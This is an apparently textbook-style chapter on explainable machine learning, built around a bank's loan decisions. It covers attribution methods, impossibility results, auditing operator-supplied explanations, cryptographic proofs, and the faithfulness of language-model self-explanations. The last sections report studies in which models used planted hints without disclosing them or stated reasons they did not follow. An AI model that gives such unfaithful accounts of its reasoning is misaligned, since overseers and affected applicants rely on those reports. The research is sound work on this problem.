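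The smallest change that would reverse a decision can also be very different for two similar applicants. Suppose a bank approves loans of up to $5,000 and secured loans of $15,000 or more, but nothing in between. Someone who asks for $9,900 is told to ask for less, and someone who asks for $10,100 is told to ask for more. Both answers are correct, because each gives the closest amount the bank would approve.

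A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, so knowing that the model would approve an applicant with an income of £45,000 doesn't show that she would repay the loan. A true counterfactual can also be incomplete. The third rule from the bank example refuses recent movers who owe more than 30% of their income, so the applicant could get the loan either by paying off debt or by staying at her current address for long enough. An explanation that mentions only the debt is correct but omits the easier option.

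### Which methods need the internal state

All of the methods described so far can work with black-box access. Others use gradients, which normally require the model's weights.

| Method | What it gives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Coefficients of a simple formula that fits nearby cases | Queries |
| Kernel SHAP | A share of the output for each feature | Queries and baseline cases |
| Anchors | A rule that is nearly always enough for the output | Queries and a way to generate similar cases |
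| Counterfactual | A small change that leads to a different output | Queries |
| Gradient | The slope of the output at this case | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | A share of the output for each feature | Gradients and a baseline case |

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline case *x*′ to the real case *x*, averages the slope for feature *i* along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in that feature:

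IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

SHAP also has versions that use the internal state to save time. Deep SHAP, for example, calculates values for small parts of a neural network and combines them.

The distinction between the two groups is less sharp for systems with few inputs. If the bank gives the auditor numerical estimates, the auditor can approximate all forty slopes by changing one fact slightly at a time, which takes about forty extra queries. The same method would take about a million queries for an image with a million pixels.

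### When the attribution and the slope disagree

Suppose a model takes one input *x* and computes *f*(*x*) = 0.6*x*² − *x*. We want to explain its output at *x* = 1, using baseline cases spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The output is *f*(1) = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The average of *x*² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the average of *x* is 1/2, so the average output is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, −0.4 − (−0.3) = −0.1. The slope is 1.2*x* − 1, which is +0.2 at *x* = 1.

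So the attribution is negative even though raising the feature raises the output. Both numbers are correct. The output falls until *x* is about 0.83 and then starts to rise, but at *x* = 1 it is still below average. The SHAP value compares the case with the baseline, while the slope gives the effect of a small change. Someone who wants a higher output and reads −0.1 as advice to lower *x* will get a lower one, because at *x* = 0.9 the output is −0.414.

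Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a baseline of 0, it gives *f*(1) − *f*(0) = −0.4, but averaged over baselines between 0 and 1, it gives −0.1. Fitting a line in the manner of LIME gives a slope of −0.4 if all points between 0 and 1 have equal weight, but +0.2 if the fit uses only points between 0.9 and 1.1. The person who runs LIME chooses how near the points must be, and here that choice determines the sign of the slope.

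### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can avoid the problem in this example. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

A method is complete if the attributions for a case always add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over the baseline. The proof's definition of linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. For such a model, a linear method gives each feature the same attribution it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

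The theorem also assumes that the class of models is moderately rich. A class is rich enough if it contains functions made of straight pieces. These functions can follow one line near the case and bend in other directions further away, and neural networks can easily represent them. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighborhood that the question is about.

Now suppose the auditor wants to use an attribution to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the chance that the auditor says yes when the correct answer is yes, and specificity is the chance that the auditor says no when the correct answer is no, each taken for the least favorable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

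specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and says yes 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 20%, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models with the same attribution and opposite behavior. The function from the last example has a simple twin:

| | *f*(*x*) = 0.6*x*² − *x* | *g*(*x*) = −0.2 − 0.2*x* |
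|---|---|---|
| Output at *x* = 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Average output for *x* from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| SHAP value at *x* = 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Slope at *x* = 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Output at *x* = 1.1 | −0.374 | −0.42 |

With one feature, completeness determines the attribution, so every complete method gives −0.1 for both models. The same construction works for any two functions that have the same output at the case itself, one rising there and the other falling. Bending the second function outside the neighborhood in question, until its average over the baseline matches that of the first, gives both the same attribution. If the models have more features, the same functions of those features can be added to both, and by linearity the attributions still match.

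An auditor who sees only the attributions cannot identify the direction of the slope, because the auditor has to treat the two models alike. If the auditor says "rises" with probability *p* for the first model, the auditor must say it with the same probability for the second. The auditor is then right about the first with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, so sensitivity is at most *p* and specificity at most 1 − *p*.

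### How much the theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real datasets, because a worst-case result doesn't show that attributions fail for the models people train in practice. They tested several attribution methods on two tasks: deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better output (recourse), and determining whether the model's output depended on a feature that should be irrelevant. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing.

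Querying the model directly can work better. To find out whether raising a feature raises the output, one can raise it by various amounts and compare the outputs. In the table above, one query at *x* = 1.1 is enough to tell *f* from *g*. This brute-force approach can take many queries, but so can Kernel SHAP, which then loses the information about direction by averaging. Bilodeau and colleagues advise specifying the task first and then choosing queries relevant to it.

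The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Anyone who knows the SHAP value and that difference can divide to recover the weight, which is the slope. People go wrong when they interpret neural networks as they would linear models.

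Gradients are not complete attributions, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. They correctly show whether a small enough change raises or lowers the output, but how small depends on the model. At *x* = 0.8, the slope of *f* is −0.04, so raising *x* slightly lowers the output, but raising it to 1.1 increases the output from −0.416 to −0.374. An applicant who can only make large changes, such as paying off a whole loan, needs to know what a large change would do.

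### When methods disagree

People who use these methods at work often see them contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

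Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants with seven features. When the methods ranked these features by importance to a neural network's predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs, less than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words had the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they ranked patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

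Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods measure different things. On the defendant data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures something closer to a contribution. A feature's slope and contribution can have opposite signs in the same model, as they do for 0.6*x*² − *x* at *x* = 1.

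When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When explanations conflict, a dishonest operator can also choose whichever one looks best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users contradictory explanations, but two methods can agree and both mislead. Given the same baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on the one-feature example, and anyone who reads the direction from them gets it wrong.

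### Attribution for language models

With a language model, the features might be the words or sentences of a prompt, and the output is text. Attribution methods can also assign shares to parts of the model's internal state. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) did this with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's intermediate values into parts that people may be able to interpret. Different attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects of the features on the output.

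Xie also tested whether the attributions could locate the change in pairs of texts that differed only by a small, known edit. The score was the chance that the method ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The attributions scored 0.79 when the edit inserted a word that expressed a feeling and 0.52 when it deleted one. An explanation that divides credit among the things present may thus miss that an output depends on something absent, such as a guarantor that a loan applicant didn't have.

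*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the failures to two causes. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, while people want to know what happens if they remove a whole word or sentence. Methods that do remove words give the model text unlike anything it saw in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. The paper's remedy is to include masked text in training, which only a developer can do.

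Removing text from the input can also give ambiguous results. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a method for selecting the input sentences that best account for a sentence in the output. To check the selection, the researchers deleted those sentences and had the model write again. The output often changed little, because a language model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. This could mean that the method selected the wrong sentences, or that it selected the right ones and the model didn't need them.

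Researchers have no single accepted test of whether an attribution is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests that are not equivalent. One removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how far the output falls. Another keeps only those features and measures how much of the output survives. A third checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Complete methods pass this third test automatically. SHAP gets a perfect score on it for 0.6*x*² − *x*, although its attribution has the opposite sign to the slope.

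A claim of improvement therefore depends on the test behind it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) studies models that write out intermediate steps before an answer. Standard methods attribute the answer directly to earlier words, so they miss a fact in the prompt that affected the answer only through an intermediate step. The paper's method traces influence through these steps. It beat the standard approach in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average, and by 16% on math problems. Both results came from tests that removed parts of the input, which have the weakness of giving the model unnatural text.

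A more practical test is whether an attribution helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Other language models, acting as auditors, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to work out its rule and predict its other decisions.

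For models with no training in explaining their decisions, the auditor predicted 75.0% of the decisions correctly from the ten examples alone. Adding gradient attributions raised this to 77.9%, and a refined version called relevance patching raised it to 79.7%. Both methods need access to the internal state. They helped much more in identifying which facts the rule used. On a score that combines missed facts and false alarms, relevance patching raised the auditor's result from 62% to 78%. The auditor could often name the right facts but not recover the exact thresholds, which attributions do not contain.

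Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program with no access to the internal state. It assumed only that the rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, and made each prediction by a vote among all the sampled trees that fit the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, almost as high as the auditor with gradients, so correctly assuming the kind of rule helped about as much as having the gradients.

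With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching gave the auditor a lead of about 10 percentage points. The lead shrank as the number of examples grew. It was also small for the most complicated rules, which used four of the ten facts. On those rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%, while always guessing the more common decision would have scored roughly 50% to 60%.

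## Checking an explanation the operator supplies

The bank that wrote the applicant's refusal letter would rather she didn't contest the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls such a situation adversarial, because the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. Most explanation methods come from cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, where nobody gains from a misleading explanation.

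The bank can mislead the applicant without miscalculating anything. It chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the baseline cases and the model itself, and Bordt and colleagues show that each choice can change the explanation. On a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could pick the one that is hardest to dispute. On another dataset, two kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on the model. An outsider can't easily object to the bank's choice, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

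A loan officer who gives false reasons risks losing her colleagues' trust over time, but the applicant gets only one letter.

### Why one explanation can't expose a false reason

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color. He can't admit this, so he tells them it's because of their white shoes. Someone he turns away can check that she is wearing white shoes and that the reason he gave counts against letting her in, but not whether he would refuse everyone else in white shoes.

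Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a person into allowed facts and forbidden ones, such as age or sex. A decision rule is acceptable if changing the forbidden facts never changes the decision. They ask whether someone who sees one refusal and one explanation can tell that the real rule is unacceptable.

She can't, because whenever she is refused, some acceptable rule would also have refused her. For every acceptable rule that would have let her in, the rule that reverses all its decisions is also acceptable and would have refused her. So half of all acceptable rules give the decision she got. If two of the ten boxes on a yes/no form are forbidden, there are 2²⁵⁶ acceptable rules, and 2²⁵⁵ of them would have refused her. A truthful explanation of any of those 2²⁵⁵ rules would pass both of her checks, even if the operator had used a different rule.

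The argument assumes that the operator gives a complete explanation for every decision, and that each explanation is true of the person and consistent with the outcome. Most operators give only partial explanations, which leaves them more room to mislead.

### How two cases can expose it

Suppose the bank refuses a 62-year-old whose debts are 35% of her income, and tells her that it refuses people who owe more than 30%. She then meets a 45-year-old whom the bank approved, although his form differed from hers only in age. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair: the allowed facts are the same, but the decisions differ. No acceptable rule can produce an incoherent pair, so this one proves that the bank's rule depends on age. Every unacceptable rule produces at least one, so an auditor who could try every possible form would always find one.

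Other conflicts prove less. If the approved person also owed 35% but had a higher income, the reason in the letter was false or incomplete, though income could explain the different decisions. Some explanations can't conflict with a second case. For example, a SHAP value of 4.5 points for debt implies nothing about what the bank will decide for someone else with the same debts.

Incoherent pairs are rare because a forbidden fact can only change the decision for people who are close enough to the cut-off. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to classify German bank customers as good or bad risks. They treated four facts as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 people who were not in the training data and replaced each person's forbidden facts with those of each of the other 49. Swapping all four changed the network's answer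 in 4.25% of cases on average, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

If 4.25% of pairs conflict, an auditor needs about 106 random pairs to have a 99% chance of finding a conflict. If only 0.27% do, the auditor needs about 1,700. Finding no conflicts limits how often the forbidden facts can matter, but it doesn't prove that the rule is acceptable. Stronger discrimination is easier to detect. If the bank would approve 50% of a set of forms with one age and 40% of the same forms with another, at least 10% of the pairs conflict.

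These figures assume the auditor can submit invented forms. Applicants who can only compare letters would have to find someone whose file matches theirs in every allowed fact.

### How many cases an audit of explanations needs

Applicants could pool their letters, or a charity could collect them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters such an audit would need. The auditor in the paper receives *n* random cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and can't submit others.

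One framework treats an explanation as a simple rule together with a local region, the set of cases in which the rule should match the model. For an anchor, the region contains every case that satisfies its conditions, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For LIME, the region is a neighborhood of the original case, and the rule is a linear formula. SHAP doesn't fit this framework because it specifies neither a region nor a rule.

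- The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the simple rule and the model disagree.
- The auditor sets a threshold γ, such as 10%, and estimates what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ.
- The locality λ is the share of the population that falls within the smallest region of any explanation.

Suppose the bank explains a refusal with the anchor "debts above 40% and less than two years at the address", and 3% of applicants meet both conditions. If the model approves one in ten of those applicants, the local loss is 10%. Among 1,000 pooled letters, about 30 will concern applicants who meet both conditions, so the auditor can use them to check the explanation. If only one applicant in a million met both conditions, the auditor would probably have no other letter to compare with the one under examination.

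Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditor can fail if the sample is too small. For almost any population, there are a model and a set of anchor-type explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of two tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the estimated share, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. They also describe an audit that succeeds with a sample of about

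1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of cases required.

The regions can be extremely small when each case consists of many facts. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres (in two dimensions, rings) with almost the same radius. The model approves cases on the inner and outer spheres and refuses those on the middle one. Suppose a linear rule is meant to explain an approval on the outer sphere and applies within some distance of it. If that distance is large, the region includes curved parts of all three spheres, and no straight cut separates the middle one from the other two, but if it is small, the region contains very few cases.

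The paper proves that in *d* dimensions, such an explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a 3^(1−*d*) fraction of the data.

| Facts per case | Largest share a reasonably accurate explanation can cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.16 billion |
| 40 | 1 in about 4 billion billion |

With 20 facts the limit λ is 3^(−19), which suggests that an audit needs roughly 1/λ cases, or about a billion. This figure shows the scale of the problem but isn't a proven minimum. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, and the proof uses a factor of 1/2,592, so the guaranteed minimum is far below a billion. The lower bound also concerns anchor-type explanations, while the spheres concern linear ones.

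Explanations may be easier to check on real data than on the spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors can check anchors for tables with few columns, because anchors are designed to have wide coverage. For images, they expect the regions to be so tiny that an explanation of one picture fits almost no other natural picture. *Learning Conditional Averages (2026)* studies a more general learning problem that includes auditing anchors, and its results support their negative conclusion.

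Passing the audit is necessary for trusting the explanations but not sufficient. If heavy debt and a recent move always occur together among applicants, as they do in the bank's record, the explanation "refused because debts exceed 40%" has a local loss of zero even if the bank uses the address rule. The auditor would then approve the explanation, even though it gives the applicant the wrong advice.

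### What honest explanations are worth

An auditor who can choose which cases to submit has more options, and truthful explanations can save that auditor a lot of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether changing one fact, such as age, ever changes a model's decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of forms that differ only in age until a pair receives different decisions.

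If the model is linear and the operator supplies the closest counterfactual, one query is enough to find the relative weights of the inputs. A linear model has a flat boundary between approval and refusal, and the shortest path to that boundary is at a right angle to it, so the changes in the closest counterfactual are proportional to the model's weights. If the closest approved form has debts six units lower, income three units higher and the same age, then debt has twice the weight of income, in the opposite direction, and age has no weight.

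For a decision tree, the explanation can be the list of tests the case went through. The auditor looks for the fact in question on the list. If it isn't there, the auditor changes the answer to one of the tests and submits the new form to explore another branch. In experiments, this took far fewer queries than using random pairs.

| Data and fact audited | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
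|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest type, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors were less reliable. In the worst case, they provide no information beyond the decisions themselves, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed for a linear model of income.

The auditor saves work because the operator has already searched the model for the closest counterfactual. If the closest approved form differs from the applicant's in both age and debts, a dishonest bank could instead report a more distant one that differs only in debts. The auditor can submit that form and confirm that the bank approves it, but would then wrongly conclude that age has no weight. To catch the bank, the auditor would have to show that a closer approved form exists, which can be computationally hard.

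Anchors are easier to verify. The auditor can estimate an anchor's precision by submitting random cases from its region. By a standard bound, 738 cases are enough to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. But testing without explanations can take fewer queries. If age changes the decision in 5% of pairs, an auditor who tests 59 pairs (118 queries) has a 95% chance of finding a conflict. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise ignoring explanations when the operator is likely to lie.

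Bordt and colleagues generalize this advice. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to query the model, and could then test it for discrimination directly. They think the same applies if the examiner has the source code and training data, since there is still no single correct explanation to check against.

Direct testing can also fail, because the operator could use one model to answer the auditor and another to make decisions about customers. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that no auditor can detect this from the answers alone. They suggest that the operator give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

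### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography can tie an operator to one model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools for this purpose, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment is a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince the applicant that a statement about the weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

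The applicant sends in her form and receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The bank commits to a random number in advance, the applicant sends one of her own, and the two numbers together determine the altered copies of her form, so the bank can't choose copies that suit it. For the linear formula, the bank proves a limit on how far the formula is from the best possible fit, which takes less computation than proving every step of the fitting.

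In tests with 300 altered copies, the bank's side took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof. The applicant's side took at most about 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each. Another version of LIME first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, which helps when every copy would otherwise get the same decision. Its proofs took almost five minutes to generate.

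Proofs are much harder to produce for larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) tested EZKL, the software library behind ExpProof, on single blocks of the kind that make up language models. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, EZKL ran out of memory for blocks wider than 512 values. NanoZK avoids this by proving parts of a block separately. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proofs for GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019. On 32 processor threads, a proof for a 16-token text took about 104 seconds for the smallest version tested and 526 seconds for the largest.

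Specialized systems that run on graphics processors are faster. The earlier system zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. Unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve hides them and takes a similar time per parameter that the model actively uses.

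At Sable's rate, proving one run of the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 24 seconds. A LIME explanation with 300 altered copies of the input would need 300 such proofs, or roughly one to two hours of computing. That might be acceptable for a disputed loan, but not for every answer from a chatbot.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The operator commits to all the intermediate values, and the client then follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking each value on the path against the committed weights. In the paper's tests, this method detected models that behaved very differently from the promised one. It doesn't prove that the output is exactly right, and it reveals some of the internal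 values.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid ExpProof proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME describes the model well. The bank can no longer change the settings from one applicant to the next, but it could still commit to settings that suit it. The proof also can't show that a clerk followed the model's decision.

It also does not rule out that the bank deliberately trained the model to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues point out that ruling this out would require a proof of how the bank trained the model. Such proofs are becoming feasible for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the proving work for one 512-token challenge took about 16 seconds for a 125-million-parameter language model and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one.

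An outsider can check some explanations for accuracy without checking the steps that produced them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) studies scores that estimate how much each training example influenced a model. Accurate scores predict how the model would behave if the developer had trained it on a different subset of the data. The paper's protocol lets a third party check these predictions by retraining the model a number of times that doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, though few outsiders are able to retrain the model at all.

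Cryptographic proofs may be more useful for direct testing than for explanations. If the bank has to prove that every decision came from the committed model, it can't use one model for the auditor and another for its customers, so any incoherent pair the auditor finds is evidence about the model its customers face. The auditor still has to choose the test cases well. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can earn a cryptographic certificate on test data its operator knew in advance and still fail on fresh data. This weakness at least partly affected six of the nine schemes examined.

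## What a model's own account of its reasoning shows

The bank's network returns only a number, so anyone who wants a reason has to compute one from its outputs or accept the bank's explanation. Suppose the bank switches to a language model, which can write out a reason itself. The model reads an application and writes "refuse". The loan officer asks why and gets a fluent answer, perhaps that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. That may be why the model refused her, or it may only be what people usually write when they turn down a loan.

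### Four kinds of text

A self-explanation is the statement a model gives, on request, of why it produced an answer. The model writes it by processing a text that now includes the application, the refusal and the officer's question, and continuing that text with likely words. It can still use the intermediate values from its first pass over the application, but it doesn't have to. Another model given the same application and refusal could write an equally convincing explanation.

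The officer might instead ask about the model's internal state and get a report such as "I was close to approving her" or "I was guessing". The report is evidence about that state only if a different state would have led to a different report.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The trace becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can help to produce the answer, while an explanation written after the answer cannot. Some operators hide the trace and show a shortened version called a reasoning summary.

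| Text | When it appears | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | After the answer, on request | How the model would decide similar cases |
| Report about an internal state | On request | Something in the computation that the answer doesn't reveal |
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | Steps that led to the answer |
| Reasoning summary | After the trace | The content of the trace |

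### Planting a hint

To find out whether such a text is faithful, an experimenter needs to know at least one factor that really did affect the answer. The simplest way is to plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
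4. Count how many of its explanations or traces for those questions mention the hint.

At the bank, an auditor could add a note to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the decision changes from "approve" to "refuse" and the model's account mentions only debts, the account omits the factor that changed the decision. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the auditor has to run the file repeatedly with and without the note to check whether the note caused the change.

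In one test from the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for it and didn't mention the pattern.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such models in 2025 and found that when the models used a hint, they disclosed it in only a minority of cases, often less than a fifth, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). The same paper cites tests by Young (2026) of 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models disclosed the hints they used at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

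*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. The paper also concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning trace. A faithfulness rate from one set of questions therefore can't serve as a general score for a model's honesty about itself.

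A failed hint test is strong evidence that a model's account is incomplete, because the experimenter knows what the account left out. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the kind of hint the experimenter thought of, and a remark about a professor is easy to put into words. *Lie to Me* separates these tests from the broader question of whether traces are faithful in ordinary use. Research has found that they often aren't. The officer doesn't know which omission to look for, because nobody planted a hint in the applicant's file.

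The test also becomes less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test relies on a weakness, the model's tendency to be swayed by the professor's opinion. If a model ignores the opinion, the experimenter has nothing to count. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

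### Predicting the next answer

Another test needs no planted factor. Like the tests of anchors and attributions, it measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. A model receives an input *x* and gives an answer *y*. A predictor then sees *x*, *y* and an altered input *x*′, and guesses the model's answer to *x*′. In the second phase, the predictor guesses again with the model's explanation *e* added:

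first guess = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

second guess = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

The model then answers *x*′, which shows whether each guess was right. The explanation is the only difference between the two phases, so comparing the accuracy of the guesses over many cases isolates its effect. The predictor can be another language model or a person, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

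Explanations have little room to help a predictor who is usually right without them. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 70% right without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations mislead the predictors.

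Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned the rows of seven datasets into short descriptions and asked a binary question about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. As altered inputs, they used other rows from the same data that differed in at most two facts, which avoids impossible cases like those SHAP can produce. Five other language models made the predictions, on 7,000 pairs of cases in all.

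Every model's explanations made predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and for the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations a user would see. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

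Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the altered case wrong after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have required going straight again, so it can't have been the rule the model followed.

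The wider data don't suggest that the main problem is models covering up biases, though that example looks like a case of it. In the income questions, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the altered case had a different level of education, while a change of sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task.

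*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to unusual behavior and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, and reports a much less favorable result. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small open-weight model to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior were often wrong.

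The loan decision is closer to the tests by Mayne and colleagues, since it is also a yes-or-no judgment on a list of facts. An officer could reasonably use the model's explanation as a rough guide to how it will judge the next application. But officers are most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks strange, and the explanations were useless for strange behavior.

A good result in this test doesn't show that the explanation came from the internal state. If a model judges heart disease roughly as a textbook would, anyone who has read the textbook can write an explanation that helps to predict the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer to the same question. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful for prediction, even when the other model was more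 capable.

### Privileged access

A model has privileged access if it knows more about itself than an outside observer could learn from its behavior. Without privileged access, asking the model about itself is at best a convenient way to get what an auditor could have worked out by querying it. Mayne and colleagues' comparison is one piece of evidence for privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, review several others and argue that the strongest claims go beyond the evidence.

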